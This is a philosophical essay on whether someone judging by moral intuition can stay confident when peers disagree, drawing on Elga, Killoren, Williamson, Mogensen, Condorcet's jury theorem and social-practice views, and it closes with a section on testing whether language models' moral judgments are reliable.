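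Suppose Edmund visits Georgia from abroad in 1850. He owns no slaves and has no money in cotton. He spends months on the plantations, listens to slaves as well as owners, and has no false beliefs about race. Slavery still seems permissible to him, and he is no more inconsistent than his opponents. Few people like Edmund may have existed, but Martha, an abolitionist who grew up in Georgia and judges by intuition, would not want her confidence that slavery is wrong to depend on whether any did. She can't accuse Edmund of greed, ignorance or confusion, and her most obvious reason for giving his judgment less weight is that he approves of slavery.

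### Disagreement about connected questions

Martha and Edmund probably disagree about many other things. He might also think that a master may flog a servant and that a husband owns whatever his wife earns. Elga thinks that disagreements like these can justify Martha in giving less weight to his view of slavery.

Elga gives the example, which McGrath also uses, of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. In Elga's version, they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are important in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside everything she thinks about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it too, and she does not regard Beth as a peer. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922 instead, Ann could use Beth's training and past results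 to estimate how good she is at arithmetic, without having an opinion about this product.

This is how Elga avoids the conclusion that anyone who gives peers equal weight must suspend judgment on every controversial question. It follows that the people we count as peers on such questions will mostly agree with us. Elga denies that this means ignoring everyone else, because we should still listen to our opponents' arguments with an open mind. Few people follow a party line on everything, and a friend who differs from Ann on only a few connected questions may still be nearly her peer.

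Elga rejects the objection that Ann should set aside her answers to all the connected questions before she assesses Beth, since Beth disputes those answers too. He replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth left. He compares Ann to someone whose opinion of Jennifer Lopez comes partly from meeting her and partly from the tabloids. That person can set aside what she read in the tabloids, but she can't set aside her belief that the earth exists and still have a view about whom Lopez dated. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but Ann's ethical and political views affect how closely she thinks such abilities correlate with good moral judgment.

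If Elga is right, Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment, but she still lacks a neutral reason to think herself the better judge. As Killoren argues about defenders of slavery, conflict over other questions doesn't show which side judges worse. Suppose Martha and Edmund disagree about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If Martha answers 90 correctly, Edmund answers at most 30 correctly, but the reverse is equally possible.

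Elga could answer that Ann isn't relying on the mere fact that she and Beth disagree, since she may have good arguments about souls or rights. This answer works better for a judge who relies on principles than for Martha, whose verdict on flogging is another intuition that Edmund does not share, and so adds a second conflict of the same kind. As Mogensen observes, someone who counts others as reliable because they agree with her can also count them as less reliable wherever they don't.

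How far a judge can discount those who disagree with her therefore depends on how much she has to set aside. If Martha and Edmund set aside only their reasoning about slavery, each can dismiss the other because they also disagree about flogging and married women's wages, but neither can if they set aside everything they disagree about. The first rule may be right about what it is rational for each of them to believe, but whichever of them is wrong will never discover the mistake by following it.

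### Faults an opponent would have to admit

Sherman looks for grounds that an opponent could accept. He believes same-sex couples should be able to marry and women should be treated more or less as men's equals, and he wants to know whether he can hold these views confidently when so many people reject them. He could say he has studied ethics, lives among gay people and women who do traditionally male jobs, and has heard moving sermons on the subject in a Unitarian church. But his opponents would say his friends corrupted him and his church indoctrinated him.

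He therefore proposes three conditions for claiming an advantage. Most people with an opinion should agree that it is an advantage, those who lack it should find this hard to deny once they think about it, and there should be a plausible explanation of why they hadn't noticed that they lack it. He thinks a willingness to consider that one may be wrong meets these conditions. Someone who refuses to consider this will almost certainly leave her mistakes uncorrected, and people readily see this in their opponents.

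A judge may also give less weight to those who disagree if she is less biased towards the status quo than they are. Nearly everyone believes that some past moral reform was right and that people resisted it for a generation or more. Sherman infers that people tend to cling to familiar moral views for longer than they should. He also mentions training in recognising mistakes such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports one's existing opinion.

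Sherman doesn't need to show that most people on his side are free of these faults. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 700 oppose same-sex marriage and 300 support it, and that 35 of the opponents and 60 of the supporters have none of the faults. Four out of five supporters then have at least one fault, but supporters still make up about 63% of the people who have none.

Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence about who has which faults. He also has not shown that his own side is free of comparable faults. He has looked for serious faults in himself and noticed none, but he concedes that this is weak evidence. So he treats each explanation as a hypothesis to test. For example, people may oppose physician-assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should approve of it more often, and others should find it less alarming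 once it becomes common. In the meantime, Sherman might vote to legalise it in Massachusetts, but he would be much less sure about an amendment to the US constitution.

An opponent could apply the same test, so it is fairer than marking people down for their answers to connected questions. But checking for these faults doesn't always favour the side Sherman expects. Many abolitionists would not have considered that slavery might be permissible, and most people today wouldn't either. If that is dogmatism, we are most dogmatic about the verdicts we are surest of. Bias towards the status quo might explain why people in Georgia defended slavery in 1850, but where same-sex marriage has been legal for many years, its supporters are now defending the status quo.

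### Slavery and the flat earth

Perhaps Martha can give Edmund's view less weight without finding anything wrong with him. Williamson (2022) argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that if there are any moral truths, ordinary people know many of them by the standards we apply to other knowledge. He considers the objection that you don't know slavery is wrong, because you would have thought it unobjectionable if you had grown up where everyone else did. In reply, he imagines a society where everyone believes the earth is flat and thinks doubters are crazy. Anyone who grew up there would have believed it too, yet we know the earth is round.

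A critic can reply that we rely on real experts about the earth, while people in the imaginary society rely on false ones, and Williamson accepts that this difference is relevant. But a moral realist can likewise say that a society that tolerates slavery has learned less about morality than ours has. A critic who won't let the realist say this may already be assuming that we don't know slavery is wrong.

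Williamson thinks of knowledge as safety from error. Someone who knows something believes it truly and could not easily have believed something false in a similar case, on a similar basis. When we truly believe that it is wrong to torture a political prisoner, there is usually no similar case in which we would believe this falsely. The mere possibility of people who would disagree does not prevent us from knowing it.

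On Williamson's account, a judge can have such knowledge without principles. Suppose a woman learns from the news that a man called Alex has been poisoned. She judges that the poisoning was premeditated and that it was wrong, and she recognises both from what she knows about the crime. Williamson doubts that she deduces its wrongness from a premise such as "every act with these non-moral features is wrong." She is likely to be surer that poisoning Alex was wrong than that any such premise is true. To check the premise, she would have to imagine an act with those features and see whether it was wrong, which would require the same ability to recognise wrongness that the premise was supposed to replace.

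Williamson accepts that the more people disagree, the less reliable they can be overall, but he thinks knowledge requires only local reliability. Suppose refusing a host's food is a cruel insult in one society and polite in another. People in the first condemn such refusals everywhere, and people in the second excuse them everywhere. Both groups misjudge refusals in the other society, but each may know how to judge a refusal in its own.

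This is a good reply to someone who thinks disagreement makes moral knowledge impossible. It helps Martha less when she has to decide how much weight to give Edmund. He could compare abolitionists to people who believe the earth is flat. Williamson can say that Edmund would be wrong, since slavery is wrong and nobody can know what is false. But that only helps someone who already knows which of them is right.

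Martha's belief may also be less safe than our belief that the earth is not flat. No society near us teaches that it is flat, but Martha's neighbours in Georgia grew up much as she did and think slavery is permissible, so she might easily have agreed with them. Similarly, if Ruth might easily have agreed with Clare about the diary, she may not meet Williamson's standard for knowledge, even if her verdict is true.

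### Does it matter whose intuition it is?

Martha might say that she trusts her intuition more than Edmund's simply because it is hers. Wedgwood (2010) defends this response in *The moral evil demons*. According to Mogensen, who quotes him, Wedgwood holds that a person may base a moral belief directly on her current intuitions, with no independent reason to think them reliable. She can't base a belief directly on someone else's intuition, because she doesn't have it. Martha can only learn that slavery seems permissible to Edmund and then decide what to make of that. If Wedgwood is right, she can trust her own intuition without independent reason to think it reliable, and need not trust his in the same way.

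Mogensen objects that a person's own past intuitions are no longer current either. He imagines reading about the trolley on the looped track and having the intuition that diverting the trolley is permissible. After a cigarette, he rereads the description with equal care, and diverting the trolley now seems wrong. He remembers his first reaction and has no reason to think that he judges better after a cigarette. Mogensen thinks he should suspend judgment, but Wedgwood's view seems to let him side with the second intuition merely because he has it now.

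Mogensen concludes that if we trust our current intuitions by default, we should trust our past and future ones equally. To extend that trust to other people's intuitions, he uses an imaginary case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which surgeons transplant each half of one person's brain into a different body. On the theory of identity that Mogensen assumes, the patient survives if only one transplant succeeds, but not if both do, since two separate people can't both be him. Suppose the patient knows beforehand what the person who receives one half of his brain will think about slavery. It would be strange if that opinion were weaker evidence because the other transplant had also succeeded.

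One of Wedgwood's examples seems to support his view. If someone told him that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral judgment would get worse. Mogensen agrees with that conclusion but explains it differently. Wedgwood would know that either his present or future self was badly wrong. He knows a lot about his present self, including that he isn't subject to any obvious bias, but nothing about how he would come to admire torture.

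Martha can reason like this about a stranger. If she hears only that someone in the next county defends slavery, she can rule out that she is drunk or has been bribed, but she can't rule this out for him. Her advantage shrinks as she gets to know him, and he has the same advantage over her until he gets to know her. When Ruth worried about her tablets, she could check that her packet was unopened, but this gives her no advantage over Clare if Clare's packet is unopened too.

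Mogensen discusses Richard Foley's argument for a more limited kind of trust in others. We learned our most basic concepts from other people, and we know that their minds work much as ours do, so it would be inconsistent to trust ourselves and not them. But when someone disagrees with us, this suggests that he is less like us than we thought, which gives us less reason to trust him. On this view Martha could give somewhat less weight to Edmund's judgment just because he disagrees with her. But he could discount hers to the same extent, and neither would have learned who judges better.

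### Ten dissenters out of ten thousand

Killoren thinks a person can sometimes discount the intuitions of people who judge as well as she does, because of how she learned of those intuitions. He imagines a watchmaker who joins tens of thousands of others, all exactly as skilled as he is, in an experiment where each makes a watch. Alex, the psychologist in charge, guesses the time and checks the others' watches one by one until he finds one that matches his guess. He brings it to the watchmaker, together with the watchmaker's own. The watchmaker's reads 11:56, and the other, made by a man called Smith, reads 11:50.

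The watchmaker can reasonably say that it is 11:56. Even excellent watchmakers sometimes make a bad watch. If one watch in a thousand ran six minutes slow, a batch of 20,000 would contain about 20 for Alex to find. Smith's watch is in the box because it agrees with a guess that the watchmaker has no reason to rely on.

Killoren then imagines a crowd of 10,000 people whom he correctly regards as his peers. If someone picked ten of them at random and slavery seemed permissible to all ten, he might have to seriously doubt his own intuition. But suppose Alex searches the crowd for ten people to whom slavery seems permissible and introduces them to Killoren. Alex could do this even if slavery seemed wrong to 99.9% of the crowd. He could probably have found ten people with the opposite intuition just as easily, so if Killoren had to give equal weight to anyone Alex brought him, Alex could decide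 what Killoren ought to believe.

How people are selected affects how much their agreement shows. Suppose that 60% of these people would find slavery permissible if it were permissible, and 40% would if it were wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that ten people chosen at random would all find it permissible is 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 in the first case and 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 in the second. Their agreement would be about 58 times as likely if slavery were permissible, so it would be strong evidence that slavery is permissible. But Alex would be practically certain to find his ten in either case, so meeting them is no evidence.

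Killoren concludes that the equal weight view is false as it stands and should apply only when an encounter with a peer's intuition is not "rigged". Sherman finds this notion too unclear to be convincing, and Killoren admits that he has no full definition. But we don't need one to understand the crowd example, because we can work out what Alex would have found in each case. Elga's version of the equal weight view may not need Killoren's amendment. It already takes into account the circumstances of a disagreement, including the fact that Alex went looking for people who disagreed.

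Ruth can use this ground without relying on any moral principle. If a campaigner introduces her to ten parents who read their children's diaries and see nothing wrong with it, she should ask how he found them. She can't discount Clare on this ground, because she told Clare about the diary without knowing what Clare would think. And if Ruth chose her friends partly because they share her views, she should be equally wary of counting their support.

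### Lisa, Rick and the two diseases

Killoren wants to extend this argument to people whom nobody has picked out for us. He imagines that one gene makes slavery seem wrong and another makes it seem permissible. A disease kills everyone in Tribe A who has the second gene, and Lisa, to whom slavery seems wrong, survives. Far away, another disease kills everyone in Tribe B who has the first gene. Lisa then discovers Tribe B and finds that slavery seems permissible to everyone there, but no one will tell her how many people died.

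Killoren says Lisa should give little or no weight to the agreement among the members of Tribe B, even if she thinks they are wiser than she is. She would have found the same agreement if slavery had seemed permissible to only 1% of them before the disease. But he sees no reason for her to trust her own intuition less than before. The disease allowed her to keep it, but she did not learn of her intuition by meeting survivors. Killoren thinks evolution and culture may have put us in a similar position. If one selection process produced our intuition that slavery is wrong and another produced other people's intuition that it is permissible, we might be able to discount theirs and keep ours.

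But Rick, who belongs to Tribe B, can reason in the same way. Everyone he met from Tribe A would have found slavery wrong, however many people there had once disagreed. Killoren accepts that after Lisa and Rick have agreed on all the facts, including what the diseases did, each may be justified in keeping their original view. He admits that this seems odd, because many people think that a body of evidence can justify only one attitude to a claim. He answers that Lisa and Rick learned parts of their evidence in different ways. Lisa learned of Rick's intuition through a rigged encounter, whereas Rick was aware of it by having it.

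This may explain how they can both be rational, but it gives Lisa no reason to think that she is the one who is right. If a traveller with no view about slavery met the survivors of both tribes, he would have no more reason to believe Lisa than to believe Rick. Lisa knows this, so to remain confident she has to say that her intuition counts for more in her own reasoning because it is hers. Killoren's argument therefore needs something like Wedgwood's basic self-trust.

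The argument is weaker still for later generations. Lisa had her intuition before the disease came, and surviving did not make it less likely to be true. Killoren says the same of her descendant Rob, who inherits the intuition in a tribe where the disease has never died out. But slavery would have seemed wrong to anyone who survived in Rob's tribe, whether or not it was wrong. Rob resembles Palme's widow in Tersman's example, who might have picked out Pettersson whether or not he was guilty. Killoren relies on his earlier claim that the causes of an intuition seldom discredit it, so anyone who doubted that claim can also doubt what he says about Rob.

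He concedes that he may have to give each Ku Klux Klan member in his own culture as much weight as himself. They may have grown up under the same influences as he did, so his encounters with their intuitions are not rigged in the way that Lisa's encounter with Tribe B was. This does not worry him much, because he believes that they are rare and that the great majority of people in his culture find slavery wrong. But he allows that if the process that produced his intuition usually makes slavery seem permissible, there may be a compelling argument that intuition is worthless.

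Martha is in this position. Killoren's argument may let her discount Edmund, who grew up abroad under other influences, but it gives her no reason to discount the people she grew up with, most of whom defend slavery. The argument lets people stay confident when their neighbours agree with them but not when they are outnumbered at home, so it is least useful to the first people to notice an injustice.

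### What Ruth can use against Clare

Ruth does not need a moral principle to check whether Clare is self-interested, hasty, missing facts or misunderstanding something, or to ask how she herself came to hear Clare's view. Connected questions are harder without one. Someone with a principle about privacy could explain why a mother who opens her son's letters is likely to misjudge the diary too. Ruth has to judge for herself which cases are alike, and Clare may disagree.

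But Ruth can use McGrath's check and look at the disagreements she and Clare have since settled. Suppose they have disagreed about other families twelve times. Clare has come round to Ruth's view in eight cases, Ruth has come round to Clare's in one, and they still disagree about three. The nine settled cases give Ruth some reason to think she is right about the diary, and Clare can accept this reason because it rests on verdicts they now share. Ruth should still ask whether Clare changed her mind because she rethought the cases or because Ruth wore her down.

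A judge can also easily look for faults only in people who disagree. Suppose Ruth asks 20 colleagues about the diary, and 12 think the plan is permissible while eight agree with her that it is wrong. Suppose also that half of each group were tired or careless. If she checks only those who disagree with her, she will discard six of them and find her side ahead by eight to six. If she checks everyone, she will find it outnumbered by six to four. She can guard against this by deciding whose judgment to count before she hears what they think.

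Edmund would pass all these checks. He could use any reason Martha has for discounting his intuition to discount hers, unless her intuition deserves more trust merely because it is hers. If it doesn't, she can remain confident that slavery is wrong only if enough other people who pass the same checks agree with her.

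## Can agreement among many people show that intuitions are reliable?

Suppose Martha meets two people who pass the same checks as Edmund, and slavery seems wrong to both of them. If Edmund's disagreement should lower her confidence, their agreement should presumably raise it. How much it should rise depends on how well people judge such questions and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

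### Three judges and a majority

Suppose three people are each right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and they decide each question by majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of them alone. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352). Adding more judges makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

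| Number of independent judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he assumed that voters' errors are independent and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a group becomes more likely to reach the right answer as it grows, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty.

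We can't determine from the theorem or from people's agreement whether their moral intuitions are right more than half the time. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous in 37% of cases (0.343 + 0.027), and so are three who are each right 30% of the time. Their agreement is therefore consistent with either level of accuracy, as Ruth's agreement with her own earlier verdicts was. Unanimous verdicts are right 93% of the time among the more accurate judges and 7% of the time among the less accurate ones. So only someone who already has reason to think that people judge better than chance can learn much from their agreement.

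### Why people make the same mistakes

If three judges who are each right 70% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time, so asking all three is no more reliable than asking one. If they instead judge separately half the time and all follow the first judge the rest of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time.

People often follow each other's judgments without admitting it. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, describes some bad ways to form a belief. Someone may pick it up from a crowd, as people did during the witch trials, or adopt it to be liked or because a dictator has made it dangerous to believe anything else. He notes that the internet now lets people join a crowd from home. If nine villagers condemn a woman because the first man to speak condemned her, their ten verdicts should count as only one piece of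 evidence.

People can also make the same mistakes without influencing each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another's votes, but a misleading witness can still fool them all. Emotion can also lead people to the same mistake. Suppose ten strangers each watch a video of a child crying in a parked car and then judge the father privately. They may all be too upset to notice him standing a few feet away, paying for petrol.

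In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) analyze what happens when a jury's evidence is misleading. In one of their examples, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors doesn't correct the error, because they all learn about the same hair. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

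For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth in 80% of trials, and each juror has a 70% chance of seeing which way it points. A single juror is right 62% of the time, either because she reads good evidence correctly or because she misreads misleading evidence (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62). A majority of three is right about 67% of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 80% of the time, and adding more jurors would not improve on that.

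A shared upbringing may limit a community in the same way. If the people who taught the woman to overlook servants also taught all her neighbours, a thousand of them can agree that her sick maid has no claim to wages. Their number makes it very likely that they were taught this, but not that what they were taught is right.

We might try to save Condorcet's result by considering only people with the same upbringing, since any remaining differences between them may be independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters, those influences will mislead most of them on some questions. On these questions each voter does worse than a coin, so the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong, as in the last column of the table. The encyclopedia accepts that larger groups tend to judge better but denies that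 very large ones are nearly infallible.

This weakens Killoren's argument about the majority who accepted slavery, and it gives Martha some support against her neighbours. Suppose a thousand people in her county repeat what their upbringing taught them about slavery, and such an upbringing gives the right answer to 70% of questions like this. Three strangers from three unconnected places, each also right 70% of the time, all say that slavery is wrong. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the strangers are right is about 84%, even though a thousand people disagree with them. Martha can count herself as a fourth stranger only if her verdict didn't come from influences she shares with the three or with her neighbours.

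However, discussion can improve judges' reliability enough to outweigh the loss of independence. If the three judges talk first, one may mention a fact that the others missed. Suppose this raises each judge's reliability from 70% to 80% but leaves them agreeing about everything. They will be right 80% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three independent judges who are each 70% reliable (78.4%). So Ruth should not avoid discussing the diary with her colleagues just to keep their verdicts independent. She can ask for their verdicts both before and after the discussion.

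### Did they reach the verdict separately?

If Ruth's colleagues write down their first verdicts in private, she can rule out that they copied each other that afternoon, but not that they all absorbed the same view years ago from the same school, newspaper or church. To find out, she would have to ask people with different histories.

How an opinion spreads also affects how strongly agreement supports it. If people in one town after another begin to condemn gambling in the week a famous preacher visits, they probably did not reach that verdict separately. If people in towns he never visited also begin to condemn it, after seeing what it did to families they knew, their agreement is stronger evidence that gambling is wrong. The evidence is stronger still if some of them own casinos, because self-interest can't explain why they condemn it.

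We can also look for shared errors on questions with accepted answers. Suppose two people each get 10 out of 100 such questions wrong. If their errors are independent, we should expect them to share about one. If they share eight, something is probably misleading them both. But this test has the same limits as any other test on undisputed cases.

When people in 42 countries all find it worse to push a man off a bridge than to divert a trolley, local upbringing is unlikely to explain their agreement. But they may all have inherited the same aversion to hands-on violence. Ruling out one shared cause of error leaves others possible, so we can never be certain that people's verdicts are independent, though we can become more confident by ruling out the most likely causes one at a time.

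### Moral intuition as a social practice

John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau try to show that moral intuitions deserve trust without treating people as separate witnesses. In *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020), they argue that having moral intuitions is part of a social practice, somewhat as perceiving, remembering and doing arithmetic are practices. They think people are warranted in relying on what a practice produces if the practice is in good working order. Backes, Eklund and Michaelson, in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, quote the six conditions that together are enough for this:

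1. Many members of the community have taken part in the practice over time.
2. Taking part is to some extent second nature, and may be practically inescapable.
3. The practice offers sophisticated ways to evaluate its results and to find and correct errors.
4. It helps competent people succeed in practical and theoretical projects.
5. Its results do not conflict on a massive scale, and they support and help to explain one another.
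6. Its results fit those of other practices in good working order in the same way.

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think moral intuition meets all six. People can test intuitions for consistency, compare them with other people's, and see whether they lead to absurd or repugnant results. They can make sure they are in a fit state to judge, consider people whom the community admires as moral examples, try out different ways of living, and reflect on their moral concepts. Good moral intuitions also help people develop a sound character, which helps them earn trust and sustain loving relationships. As for disagreement, people sometimes disagree about the colour of an object too, but they can often settle the matter by looking again in better light.

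The first two conditions make the theory social, but the case for trusting intuitions rests mostly on the others. The fifth is a problem for someone who judges without principles, because her verdicts may be consistent but do little to explain or support each other. She could reply that the practice as a whole needs to be coherent, and that other participants supply the connections. But then she relies on their principles to show that her intuitions are trustworthy, even though she never uses those principles to judge an act.

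### Albert's laboratory

Backes and colleagues doubt that the social conditions contribute anything. They imagine that Albert has invented a reliable way to identify strains of coronavirus and has told only the people in his laboratory. The method meets the other conditions, but it hasn't become second nature to anyone, and everyone, including Albert, has to follow a checklist. This doesn't seem to make his results less trustworthy. People might even grow careless if the method became second nature. It would also make no difference if Albert had told nobody.

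In a 2023 reply, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau maintain that social factors do improve the standing of moral intuitions. This has some merit, because the example stipulates that Albert's method is reliable. If we didn't know whether it was, we would want other laboratories to check whether it gave them the same results. Other people can likewise help to show whether someone's moral intuitions are reliable, but they help because they judge separately. A practice that everyone has taken part in since childhood may make their verdicts less independent, so the first two conditions could make agreement weaker evidence.

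### The sober astrologer

The other four conditions may not connect moral intuitions with the truth either. Backes and colleagues object that a set of moral views can be perfectly consistent and still monstrous. Their example is a slightly more consistent version of the men who rule Gilead, the dictatorship in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*. These men could compare their intuitions and find that they agree completely.

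Backes and colleagues then consider whether the ways of evaluating intuitions would make them more accurate. An astrologer can make sure he is sober before casting a horoscope and study the astrologers whom others most admire, but neither will improve his predictions. Alchemists could reflect on their concept of antimony, which plausibly combined a description of the substance with an evaluation of it, without learning any chemistry. Backes and colleagues can't see how trying out different ways of living would make intuitions more accurate, and they say that Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't explain how it would.

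Nadia's year on the hospital ward suggests an answer to this last point, since she learned what it is like for patients when nobody tells them the truth. Ruling out drink or anger can also improve the judgment of someone who otherwise judges well. But these methods make people more reliable only if their intuitions already respond to the truth to some extent, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Moral intuition also meets the sixth condition more easily than astrology does, because astrology makes predictions that anyone can compare with events, while a verdict on slavery predicts very little and so gives other practices fewer chances to conflict with it.

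The argument from success has a similar weakness. If engineers use a theory to control a machine precisely, their success is some evidence that the theory is accurate. Backes and colleagues deny that loving relationships are evidence of the same kind, because people in Gilead might also love and trust each other. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that philosophers could hardly make progress in ethics without intuitions. But philosophers can make progress by working out which views are compatible, without getting closer to the truth. If progress means getting closer to the truth, the argument assumes that the intuitions are reliable.

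### Which practice, and under what conditions?

Backes and colleagues also ask why moral intuition should count as a practice of its own. Some of the other examples, such as memory, are ways of finding things out, and others, such as arithmetic, are subjects. Moral intuition combines the two. If we assess intuition in general, its record in physics and biology is poor. It would be odd to make an exception for moral intuition without explaining the difference, just as it would be odd to say that perception is untrustworthy except when we perceive colours. If we assess moral thinking in general, we have to include beliefs that people reached by argument, so a good result would not show that intuitions are trustworthy. Moral intuitions may also be side effects of existing moral beliefs, in which case there may be no separate practice to assess.

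Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply by defending both the reliability of the practice and their way of identifying it. Intuition can be good in one field and bad in another, since chess experts probably have reliable intuitions about chess. But we know that the experts' intuitions are exceptional because other people can see who wins.

The comparison with perception also suggests that intuitions may be less reliable in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. In 2015 huge numbers of people disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph, and looking again did not settle the disagreement. Backes and colleagues explain that human colour vision is adapted to daylight and to the limited range of colours found in nature, and is less dependable in other conditions. People may similarly have evolved to think about responsibility when the effects of an action were usually direct and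 quickly visible. A single flight or hamburger is very unlikely to affect whether anyone is harmed, and people's intuitions about such choices conflict.

This objection is stronger against some moral intuitions than others. Ruth's friend is about to hurt a boy she lives with, who could find out tomorrow, and people have long had to judge betrayals within a family. Buying cheap meat every week is much less familiar in this sense, because the buyer never sees the animals and one purchase may not affect any of them. If Backes and colleagues are right, the agreement of nearly everyone she knows that buying the meat seems fine is weaker evidence than equally wide agreement about the diary would be. But their explanation is partly speculative, and people can disagree even about acts with direct effects, as they do about the diary.

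### When the intuitions only have to be ours

Lenman thinks the search for a connection with independent moral facts is a mistake. On his view, someone who calls murder wrong is, roughly, expressing her unwillingness to accept rules for her community that would permit it, rather than describing such a fact. He therefore sees moral inquiry as more like a political process, in which people look for rules they can all accept and live by, than like science. Lenman agrees with the philosopher Bernard Williams that the intuitions people bring to this process have authority because those intuitions are theirs, and need not be correct in some ultimate sense.

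If this is right, agreement is part of what moral inquiry aims at, and we need not treat it as the testimony of many witnesses. Condorcet's theorem would not apply in the same way, because it assumes that one answer is correct whatever the voters decide. Learning that an intuition has an evolutionary cause would also matter less. Lenman says that we probably care so much about children because we are mammals who raise a few young with great care, but he finds that his concern for children easily survives this knowledge. He would, however, give up a feeling that cycling to work is wrong if he learned that a hypnotist had produced it.

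The obvious worry is that moral inquiry would then be mob psychology, with nothing to distinguish considered agreement from a witch-hunt. Lenman answers that people form moral beliefs well when they pay attention to the right things. In his example, Ian at 13 bullies a smaller boy, Mark, because he finds Mark's reactions funny. By 15 Ian has noticed how much distress he caused and no longer thinks it matters whether the reactions were funny, which Lenman says is clearly an improvement. By contrast, people who settle a dispute by combat learn who fights better, which has nothing to do with who was wronged.

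The claim that Mark's distress matters and his funny reactions don't is already a moral judgment. Lenman accepts this. He thinks most of moral epistemology is part of ethics, because it asks which ways of forming moral beliefs are good. His position is consistent, but it can't reassure someone who wants to know, without relying on moral judgments, whether her intuitions are reliable.

Lenman's view also gives less authority to intuition alone than it first seems to. He starts from considered judgments rather than gut reactions, and wants people to examine them together until they reach rules that everyone in the community can accept. He admits that including everyone is a moral commitment. An agreement among white Georgians in 1850 would presumably have had little authority for him, since the people they enslaved had no part in it.

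### Practices that nearly everyone accepted

We can sometimes show that a widely accepted practice was mistaken without using any moral intuition. A court that hanged a woman for ruining the harvest by magic was wrong about what she had done. When two men fought to settle whether one had stolen from the other, the result was no evidence of who took the money. But Lenman mentions that many people once thought it permissible for a person to enslave another or for a husband to force sex on his wife, and that some still do. They need not have been wrong about what happened. When we say they were wrong about what was permissible, we rely on moral judgments of the kind we are trying to test.

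Suppose nearly everyone who has a say in a society accepts slavery for two centuries, and nearly everyone rejects it for the next two. If both groups are judging the same practice, one group is wrong. We don't need to decide which one to conclude that a moral verdict can be false even when it is widespread, stable and automatic.

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that the practice corrected its own mistake, as their third condition requires. But Edmund would say that it lost sight of the truth, and the fact that the later view replaced the earlier one doesn't show that he is mistaken. Lenman cites Ronald Dworkin's remark that he can test his moral convictions only by using other moral convictions. Such tests can still be worth something. If people who have never thought about slavery judge that it is wrong to separate a child from her mother for money, they give Martha some support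 independent of her verdict about slavery, though the support is weak if they and Martha were taught by the same sermons.

How a society changed its mind matters for the same reason. If several societies with little contact with each other had all rejected slavery after listening to former slaves, their agreement would be better evidence than if one had rejected it and the others had copied it or been forced by its navy to follow. Even then, a historian would have to consider whether something else had changed all their minds, such as new machines that made slave labour less profitable.

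## How can the moral judgments of AI systems be shown to be reliable?

Ruth could also ask a chatbot whether her friend may read the diary. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which companies train first to predict the next words in a vast amount of text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose the answer is that reading the diary would be wrong. It may come without a principle, and neither Ruth nor the company that built the model has a list of correct answers to check it against.

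It is doubtful whether anything *seems* wrong to a language model. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, human-like conversation is not enough reason to think that a system has human-like experiences. We can still ask what share of a model's verdicts are true, since that depends only on the verdicts. Ruth may trust herself by default, but she needs evidence that the model judges well before she trusts it. One reason for trusting other people's intuitions is that their minds work much as ours do, which may not be true of a model.

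### Good answers and good reasons

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who helped write it, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Moral performance is giving morally acceptable answers, while moral competence is giving such answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

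Which of these a model has can matter even to someone who only wants true verdicts. A model may succeed without understanding, just as people recognise dollar bills very well without understanding what makes them money. But testers can try only a few of the cases a model will meet, and its success is more likely to continue if it responds to the right features. Boris condemned every ordinary murder because he noticed that someone had died, so his high score didn't show how he would judge a patient who asked to die. Haas and colleagues similarly think that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

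Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. One is the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) explain in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Its training data probably included the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have written about them, so it may repeat a good answer that it could not have worked out. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer by guessing what the tester hopes to hear, such as one of theirs about artificial insemination and a very complicated family tree. They also want testers to ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

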